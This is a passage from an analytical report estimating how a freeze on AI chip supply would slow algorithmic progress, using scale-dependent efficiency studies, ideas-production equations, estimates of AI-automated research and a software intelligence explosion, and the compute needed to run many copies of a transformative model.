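Developers who are catching up have advantages that the leader lacks. They know that the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, which came from a much larger training run. Catch-up progress can therefore be much faster than frontier progress, though the GPT-2 figure shows that it isn't always.

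Nobody can copy a transformative model before one exists, so only frontier progress counts towards building the first one. Catch-up progress determines how soon a group with few chips could train a model with dangerous abilities that another model already has.

### Gains that appear only with more compute

Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The Transformer, introduced that year, replaced it and is the basis of today's language models. If the Transformer is more efficient than the LSTM by the same factor at every scale, developers benefit equally whatever the size of their training runs. But if its advantage grows with the size of the training run, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more chips.

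Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small models on eight older Nvidia chips. They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which turns the model's errors into corrections, and the method of tracking word order. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

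The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the actual model was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenization, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total gain to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

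To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. They were about 8 times as efficient as the LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating the two curves to the size of 2017's training runs makes Transformers 77 times as efficient. At about 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the scale of 2023, the extrapolation makes even an early Transformer 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

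A second gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Developers who followed an influential 2020 recipe made their models too big and trained them on too little text. Switching to the Chinchilla recipe makes little difference for small runs but cuts the compute needed at the 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. The gains that depend on scale and those that don't multiply to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88 percent of that total.

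The exact total is unreliable because it is extrapolated from tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000, even though the curves still matched the measured results at the small end. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in all of these variations.

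Sanderson and colleagues provide some independent support. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Sanderson group had already suggested in 2025 that the Transformer's advantage might depend on scale. The Sanderson group put that advantage at 20 to 50 times for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found gains of only about 1.7 times from components such as a newer method of encoding word order.

#### What a freeze would take away

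After a cutoff, developers would keep all the gains already available at today's scale. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still get the full benefit of the Transformer. The large-scale figures are therefore right for converting a 2026 run into 2020 FLOP, as in the comparison with Cotra's anchors.

Estimates of algorithmic progress that include gains from larger training runs are the wrong ones for predicting progress during a freeze. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the models are twice as efficient at every scale, so the rate of progress is zero. The apparent progress in this example came entirely from larger runs, without any new invention, and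 would stop once developers could no longer make their runs larger.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much slower progress would have been at a fixed scale, using somewhat different figures from Gundlach's study. With all runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, growing 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Most of that slower progress came from a single invention, the Transformer. Another invention of that size might or might not come during a freeze.

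A shortage of chips could also stop researchers from noticing good ideas. A method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test, and some methods that work in small tests do harm in large runs. Forethought cites a study of data filtering which found that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but hurts large ones. Researchers therefore have to test promising methods at close to full size, which takes a lot of chips.

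#### Why a freeze might cost less than that

However, today's chips would allow many such tests. The world's end-2025 stock could support about a hundred training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP every 100 days if the owners pooled their chips. Only a handful of models have ever been trained at that scale, so there could be good methods that already work there but that nobody has had time to find.

Forethought makes a similar point about the future in general. If each new scale brings its own useful methods, the number of discoveries at earlier scales is weak evidence of how many the next will bring. Scale dependence makes past progress at a fixed scale look slower, but it also makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress.

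While chips were getting more plentiful every year, researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best in huge runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might instead develop algorithms that make better use of smaller runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

They also describe the opposite extreme, in which

capability = training compute × the smaller of (algorithms, training compute)

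If this were true, better algorithms would help only until they caught up with the available compute. Research could then continue for decades without making any model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, not an estimate, and the evidence from LSTMs and Transformers is much too limited to show how closely it matches reality.

### The ideas equation with constant compute

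The equation that Whitfill and colleagues borrowed from economics shows what happens if scale dependence is not a problem and a freeze only limits the number of experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, k measures the returns to experiments, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Doubling experiment compute doubles the rate of improvement if k is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if k is 0.5, which could happen if many of the extra experiments repeat each other. If β is 0, the same amount of research always produces the same percentage improvement, while if β is above 0, each further percentage point takes more research than the last.

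Now suppose that E stays constant from the day of the cutoff. Let A be 1 on that day, and let g be its growth rate at that moment. The equation becomes dA/dt = g × A¹⁻ᵝ, which means that Aᵝ grows by the same amount, βg, every year. Starting from 1, it reaches 1 + βgt after t years, so

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Growth slows from the first day but never stops. With β = 1, for example, A rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage.

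If algorithms were improving by a factor of 3 each year at the cutoff, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and the equation gives the following gains.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 3 | 243 | 59,000 | 4 years |
| Freeze, β = 0.25 | 2.6 | 32 | 197 | 8 years |
| Freeze, β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 14 | 42 | 16 years |
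| Freeze, β = 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 90 years |

The freeze makes little difference in the first year. A developer whose algorithms improve by a factor of 2.1 or 2.4 instead of 3 might not notice the change, because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. After five years, the gain is 17 times smaller than it would be without a freeze at β = 0.5, and 37 times smaller at β = 1.

A freeze therefore matters more when algorithms have a larger gap to close. By the estimates for a time horizon of one working month, OpenAI's expected chips fall short by a factor of either 2.5 or 12.5, depending on how much compute the starting model used. With constant experiment compute, closing the smaller gap takes 11 to 14 months, compared with nine months if algorithms keep improving by a factor of 3.5 a year. Closing the larger gap takes about four years if β is 0.5 and nine years if β is 1, compared with two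 years at the steady rate.

The effect is far greater for the middle of Cotra's distribution, about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at a steady threefold pace, the world's end-2025 chips would be enough in about 2033. With a freeze at the end of 2026, it would take another 66 years at β = 0.5 and more than 1,200 at β = 1. Under the same equation and with the same chips, a freeze would therefore delay a nearby threshold by a few months but put a distant one practically out of reach.

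### How quickly ideas get harder to find

There is good evidence that β is greater than zero. Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report similar evidence from studies of software and AI algorithms.

The exact value of k/β is harder to determine. Under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1. They base the figure for research effort on staff and experiment compute, which have each grown about that fast. Whitfill and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

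A ratio of 1 means only that β equals k. If twice as many experiments produce twice as much progress, both are 1, and a hundredfold gain under a freeze takes 90 years. If both are 0.5, it takes 16 years. Growth rates alone don't show which case is correct. A freeze slows progress more when experiments are more productive, because if tripling the experiments every year was a powerful boost and algorithms still improved only threefold a year, ideas must have been getting harder to find very quickly, and constant compute could not keep up.

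The ratio also depends on the estimate of past progress. The next table gives β for slow, middle and fast rates of algorithmic progress, assuming that research effort tripled every year before the cutoff.

| Algorithmic progress before the cutoff | k | Implied β | Gain after 5 years of freeze | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times a year | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | Over 2,000 years |
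| 1.9 times a year | 0.5 | 0.86 | 5 | 93 years |
| 3 times a year | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 90 years |
| 3 times a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 16 years |
| 10 times a year | 1 | 0.48 | 50 | 7 years |
| 10 times a year | 0.5 | 0.24 | 250 | 4 years |

A high estimate of past algorithmic progress implies both a faster pace at the cutoff and a smaller slowdown afterwards, because it also means that ideas were not getting much harder to find. If Ho's figure of 10 times a year is right, a freeze would probably stretch the wait for a hundredfold gain from two years to between four and seven. If most past progress came from larger runs, as the Forethought calculation suggests, the gain over five years would probably be only 3- to 5-fold.

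The bottom two rows are probably too optimistic. Research effort at some companies has recently grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If much of the recent progress came from such an increase, the ratio is lower than the table assumes and β is higher.

Progress is also less even than a smooth equation implies. In Gundlach's reconstruction, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Some sources of improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which can improve by at most a factor of two if it is already 50 percent efficient. And if training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, cutting one step's compute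 to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain has to come from the other step.

### Experiments first, one large run later

Experiments and training runs compete for chips at any one time, but chips can be reused. During a long freeze, a developer could spend several years on experiments and then put every chip into a single 100-day training run using the best methods found. That run would benefit from all the algorithmic progress made by then and use the maximum available compute. A developer who expected the freeze to last would have a strong reason to do this, although few companies could survive for years without releasing new models.

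Developers could also move chips from other work into research. A company that divides its compute equally between research and serving customers could run about twice as many experiments if it shut down its products. With k and β both at 1, the gain after five years would rise from 6.5 to 12, which is modest given that the company would lose all its revenue.

Hiring more people is another option. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of the equation in which people account for about two thirds of research effort and compute for the rest, and they note that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing that fast on constant compute, with β = 1 and a starting pace of 3 times a year, algorithms would improve about 14-fold in five years instead of 6.5-fold. A hundredfold gain would take 11 years instead of 90, but by then the company would have about 155 times as many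 employees, so hiring could not sustain this for long. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than people, as long as there are chips to run them.

#### When chips fail

The gains so far assume that every chip keeps working. If chips last six years on average, about 15 percent fail each year, so the number of experiments also falls and progress has an upper limit. If k and β are both 1 and efficiency initially grows at a rate of 3 times a year, algorithms can never become more than 7.6 times as efficient as they were at the cutoff. If k and β are both 0.5, the limit is 58 times.

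The same failures also lower the compute ceiling, so the product of the two, the left side of the original inequality, rises and then falls. It peaks after a little over three years in the first case, at 2.2 times its value on the day of the cutoff, and after about six and a half years in the second, at 4.8 times.

If chips wear out at this rate and human researchers make all the progress, a threshold more than five times out of reach on the first day stays out of reach. This cap is much tighter than the one the equation gives for a constant stock, but it depends on a guess about how long chips last. The limit on algorithmic progress would disappear if staff grew fast enough to make up for the lost experiments. It would also be much higher if algorithms were improving faster before the cutoff. At 10 times a year, with k at 0.5 and β at 0.24, the limit rises from 58 to about 5,000.

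### Does compute drive nearly all progress?

Some researchers think algorithms depend so heavily on hardware that the distinction between them is partly an illusion. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* supports this view by pointing out that researchers had many of the essential ideas decades before they had machines that could use them. In 1948, Claude Shannon described how to predict the next piece of an English text from statistics, and in 1957, Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the ancestor of today's artificial neurons.

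Early AI researchers had far less computing power than researchers have today. A model such as Claude Opus takes around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to MIT FutureTech. That would cost about $105 million today, compared with about $12 billion in 2012. On ENIAC, which the US Army acquired in 1946, it would have cost around 70 million times today's world economic output. With better machines, early researchers would have seen sooner which ideas worked, and the field would have attracted more people and money.

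Evidence from outside AI fits this view. In a 2013 study that Hernandez and Brown discuss, Katja Grace found that in chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem, gains from better algorithms were typically 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Such similar rates in so many fields would be an odd coincidence if the two processes were unrelated, but they make sense if better hardware is what allows researchers to find and use better algorithms. Epoch AI accepts this argument only tentatively, and Grace warned that progress in the fields she studied was probably unusually fast.

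This history is a weaker guide to a freeze than it first appears. Ideas were useless on a machine that performed 500 operations a second, but that doesn't show that the ideas for transformative AI need more than the 10²⁹ FLOP that existing chips can provide. If good ideas often go unused for decades until the right hardware exists, today's hardware may already be enough for some that are still unused, and a freeze would give researchers time to go back to them.

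Epoch AI took the more optimistic view of fixed compute in May 2026, when it considered what would happen if the leading developers could no longer increase their compute so quickly. It saw no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. The chips would also get better, and companies could continue to do research and train new models on the compute they had.

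A cutoff would remove the first two reasons, since nobody would receive new chips of any kind. The third would remain, and the ideas equation supports it. New models would keep appearing, each better than the last, but the improvements would get smaller. If the chips don't wear out, β = 1, and algorithms are improving 3-fold a year when the freeze begins, they improve 2.1-fold in its first year and 1.2-fold in its fifth.

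## Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

AI systems that do research could counter the slowdown after a cutoff, because their number can grow without new chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next improvement. Better training methods also produce more capable AI researchers from the same compute.

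If the feedback loop of AI improving AI software were strong enough to make progress accelerate, the result would be a software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion. A freeze on chips would then do little to hold AI back.

### When the loop accelerates

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that experiments are not a limit. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency A. The ideas equation then becomes

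dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Aᵏ

Here k measures the returns to all research effort, not only to experiments. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to Aᵏ⁻ᵝ, so progress accelerates if k is greater than β and slows if k is smaller.

If β = 1 and algorithms are improving threefold a year when the freeze starts, constant research effort makes them 6.5 times as efficient in five years. With the loop running, the gain is 41-fold if k is 0.8 and 243-fold, the same as without a freeze, if k is 1. If k is 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, which means it has stopped describing anything physical. So the loop can undo much of a freeze's effect even when it is too weak to accelerate.

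AI researchers need chips to run on, so chip failures would weaken their contribution. If k and β are both 1 and chips last six years on average, the total gain cannot exceed 729-fold, which is still far above the 7.6-fold limit without AI researchers.

This equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform.

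For AI researchers to make up for missing chips, their efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, but the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates one return for efficiency and another for capability. A return must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability is 3.45. It is based on the growth of time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

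Efficiency is therefore more likely to be the obstacle, though both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grows fastest.

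The model keeps the number of chips fixed, as a cutoff would. But it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, and such a shortage is the main reason to doubt that the loop would work on a frozen stock of chips.

### How experiments could limit the loop

A million AI researchers who share the same chips may have many more ideas than they can test. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. A common one, applied to AI research, is

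research speed = (½Eʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r)

E is experiment compute and L is research labour (human or AI), and both equal 1 today. The parameter r (ρ in most of the literature) determines how well one can replace the other. If r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research speed approaches a limit of 2^(−1/r) times today's. With r = −0.4, for example, unlimited labour makes research only 5.7 times as fast.

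Economists often restate r as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits total output.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
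|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

A tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect in most rows. The rows differ greatly only once AI systems supply hundreds or thousands of times today's research labour.

#### A speed limit still allows progress

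A limit on research speed does not limit how good algorithms eventually become. In the ideas equation, research at 5.7 times today's speed produces 5.7 years of progress in one year. With β = 1, a hundredfold gain on constant chips takes 90 years at today's research effort, 16 years at 5.7 times the speed, and less than three years at 32 times. These are best cases because they assume a practically unlimited AI workforce from the first day.

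Even a large speed-up in research may not be enough to reach a distant threshold. With the world's end-2025 chips, and algorithms improving threefold a year up to the end of 2026, developers would still be short of the middle of Cotra's distribution by a factor of about 1,400. If β is 1, closing that gap under a freeze would take more than 1,200 years at today's research effort, or nearly 40 years if research went 32 times as fast. If β is 0.5, it would take 66 years at today's effort, or about two years at the faster speed.

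Chip failures do limit total algorithmic gains. With β = 1 and an average chip life of six years, the gains cannot exceed 38-fold at 5.7 times the speed or 212-fold at 32 times the speed, because experiments limit the speed and fewer of them can be run each year as chips fail.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the mix of researchers and compute that minimizes its costs. Such a company uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of this shift shows how easily one can replace the other.

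The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute depends heavily on how compute is measured. It is 2.58 when compute is measured in FLOP, which makes the two strong substitutes. But it falls to −0.10 when compute is measured by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

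Relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. Labour's share of spending fell over the same period. If compute is measured in FLOPs, companies shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would with substitutes. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, they shifted spending towards the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

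Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That assumption nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

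The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They consider the results qualitatively similar, but with an elasticity below 1, unlimited labour no longer gives unlimited speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast. For a chip freeze, that is much closer to having no limit than to the limit implied by the second estimate.

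The distinction between FLOP and near-frontier experiments also matters less if chips are frozen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if the compute each experiment needs grows in proportion to the largest training runs. After a cutoff, those runs would eventually stop growing, so each near-frontier experiment would stop needing more compute. The number of such experiments would then hold steady instead of falling, although better algorithms still could not increase it.

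#### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economic estimates from other industries exaggerate how much limited compute would slow AI research. Those estimates put r, a measure of how easily labour can replace capital, between −1.2 and −0.15. If they applied to AI research, it could become at most about 2 to 100 times as fast. Epoch AI had used a figure from US manufacturing, equivalent to r = −0.4, to argue that the loop of AI improving its own software would run out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

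Davidson objects partly to the data. In typical studies the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

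He also points out that if better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments as the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that only near-frontier experiments matter and better algorithms don't increase their number.

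This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is weaker than it first appears. The number of researchers rose sharply over the same decade, and some of the measured progress may have come from the larger runs themselves, as Gundlach's experiments suggest. Neither the number of researchers nor the size of runs would keep growing in the same way after a cutoff.

Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. He works backwards to this range from his judgement of which maximum speeds are plausible, rather than from a measurement. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. Someone who finds a maximum of 10 believable has little reason to accept his range, and he acknowledges that sceptics could take this position.

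He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden also consider smaller explosions. They give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

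If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, three years of progress would increase effective compute about 3,400-fold. That would more than close the 1,400-fold gap to the middle of Cotra's distribution. However, the forecast applies once AI has automated AI research, and a cutoff could come before that.

### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

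Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is not yet self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, each additional point is associated with roughly 15 percent more effective compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself.

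To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be lower. But the gain per point has probably been rising, in which case the average understates its latest value.

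Even a gain of 9 percent per point would matter in a freeze. It would make the feedback about 56 percent as strong as it must be to keep algorithmic progress from slowing. If that strength stays constant, β = 1 and algorithms start out improving threefold a year, they would become 16 times as efficient in five years on constant chips. Without the feedback, they would become 6.5 times as efficient. A hundredfold gain would take about 14 years with the feedback and 90 without it. This calculation ignores any shortage of experiments.

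#### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on AI-led research comes from AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish. The companies reported all of the following figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected.

- In a survey, Anthropic staff put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at roughly fourfold.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
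- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster algorithms improve. Engineers may merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. But according to Tadepalli, it published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't tell from the ratings which tasks still depend on people.

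METR found that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic had doubled. This finding is more useful, because it concerns the speed of progress itself and comes from outside the company. But Anthropic's chip supply was still growing at the time, so the finding doesn't show what the same AI researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

An experiment by METR shows how AI researchers might run into limits. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of additional speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. If this pattern holds for AI research in general, running many more copies of the same model would add little,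 and further progress would require a better model. This is only weak evidence, because the agents' results come from a single run on a narrow task.

*What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also finds that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but says newer systems are probably getting close.

### How long a freeze would delay a milestone

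Even if AI researchers are already speeding up progress, a freeze still slows them down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides a simple model for estimating by how much. The model is about how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and it ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, capability F grows according to

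dF/dt = φ(F) × √(research compute)

The factor φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, so it represents the feedback loop. In Gan's example it rises tenfold from start to end. The pace grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year and grows at a monthly rate of g = ln 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.058.

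The calculation of a freeze that follows is this report's own. Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) leaves only capability on one side and only compute and time on the other. The amount of research needed to get from one capability level to another is therefore the same with or without a freeze. If a milestone is T months away with growing compute, the research needed is the sum of e^(gt) over those months, which comes to (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g. With compute frozen at its starting level, developers do one unit of research a month, so

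months to the milestone under a freeze = (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

| Months at full speed | Months under a freeze | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 18 | 32 | 14 |
| 24 | 52 | 28 |
| 36 | 121 | 85 |
| 60 | 537 | 477 |

The freeze hardly affects a milestone six months away, but it adds seven years to the wait for one three years away. φ(F) drops out of the formula. Stronger feedback from AI researchers brings the milestone closer and so reduces T, but it doesn't change the delay for a given T. An explosive loop could therefore make a freeze nearly useless, but only because the milestone was already close when the freeze began.

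#### What the calculation assumes

Gan assumed the square root rather than estimating it from data, and the length of the delay depends heavily on it. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, a milestone 24 months away would take 130 months under a freeze. If it rose only with the fourth root of compute, the milestone would take 35 months. The less research speed depends on compute, the more AI researchers can do without new chips, so this assumption plays much the same role as the elasticity of substitution.

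The delay also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the cutoff. If it had doubled every six months, which is close to the fourfold annual growth expected for OpenAI in 2026, the 24 months become 52. The world's total capacity has been growing more slowly, at about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the 24 months become 40.

The model measures time from the point when machine learning engineering is automated, so applying the formula from today's systems assumes that the same equation already holds. The model also assumes that better research is always enough to reach the next level of capability, however large a training run that level might need. If transformative AI requires a larger run than the chips allow, the real delay would be longer than the model predicts.

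Developers could shorten the 52 months by moving chips out of other work. In Gan's example, a company uses half of its compute for capability research. Raising that share to 95 percent on the day of the cutoff would cut the time to 38 months. The reduction is modest because nearly doubling the compute makes research less than 1.4 times as fast.

Chip failures have the opposite effect. With an average chip life of six years, a milestone 24 months away at full speed takes 64 months under a freeze, and one 36 months away takes 22 years. A milestone more than about 39 months away is never reached, because the chips wear out before they have supported enough research.

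## The chips needed to run a transformative system

A trained model has no effect on the economy until someone runs it, and Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that many copies are at work. After a cutoff, all of those copies would have to share the existing chips. The number that could run at once is

copies = (chips × peak speed × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

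### From chips to copies

The first bracket is the number of operations the chips actually perform each second, and the second is the number one copy uses each second. For each token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each parameter used to produce that token, so FLOP per token is about twice the number of active parameters.

Take the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, a model with one trillion active parameters, and a utilisation of 10 percent, which is lower than in training because inference (running a finished model) makes heavier demands on memory:

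20 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ tokens per second

Two billion tokens a second is enough to run 40 million copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 200 million at 10. Ten tokens are seven or eight words, so even the slower copies run at about twice human reading speed.

Copies can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. The 200 million slow copies would work as many hours as 830 million full-time workers, and the 40 million fast copies as many as 170 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

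But nobody knows how large a transformative model would be. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the most that the end-2025 stock could support in 100 days, would produce a model with about 29 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Cotra's neural network anchors assume an even more demanding model, which performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thought. The table compares these models with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with 32 billion active parameters. It assumes 10 tokens a second for the first three models and human speed for Cotra's.

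| Model | FLOP/s per copy | Copies on the end-2025 stock | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 billion | 26 billion |
| One trillion active parameters | 2 × 10¹³ | 200 million | 830 million |
| 29 trillion active parameters | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7 million | 29 million |
| Cotra's transformative model | 10¹⁶ | 400,000 | 1.7 million |

If Cotra is right about the size of a transformative model, the world's chips could run an AI workforce equal to less than 2 percent of American knowledge workers. A developer could therefore train a transformative model during a freeze but lack the chips to transform the economy with it.

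### Memory and long contexts

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips must also fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token. In a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, the arithmetic for one token of a trillion-parameter model takes about three millionths of a second. Reading the parameters takes about 300 times as long, even at four bits each, so a rack serving a single user would spend almost all its time reading memory rather than computing.

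Operators serve many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each user also has a cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chips must read separately for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6 that let us calculate when the caches hold as much data as the model itself. This happens with 1,800 users if each has about 8,500 tokens of text, but with only about 120 users if each has 128,000.

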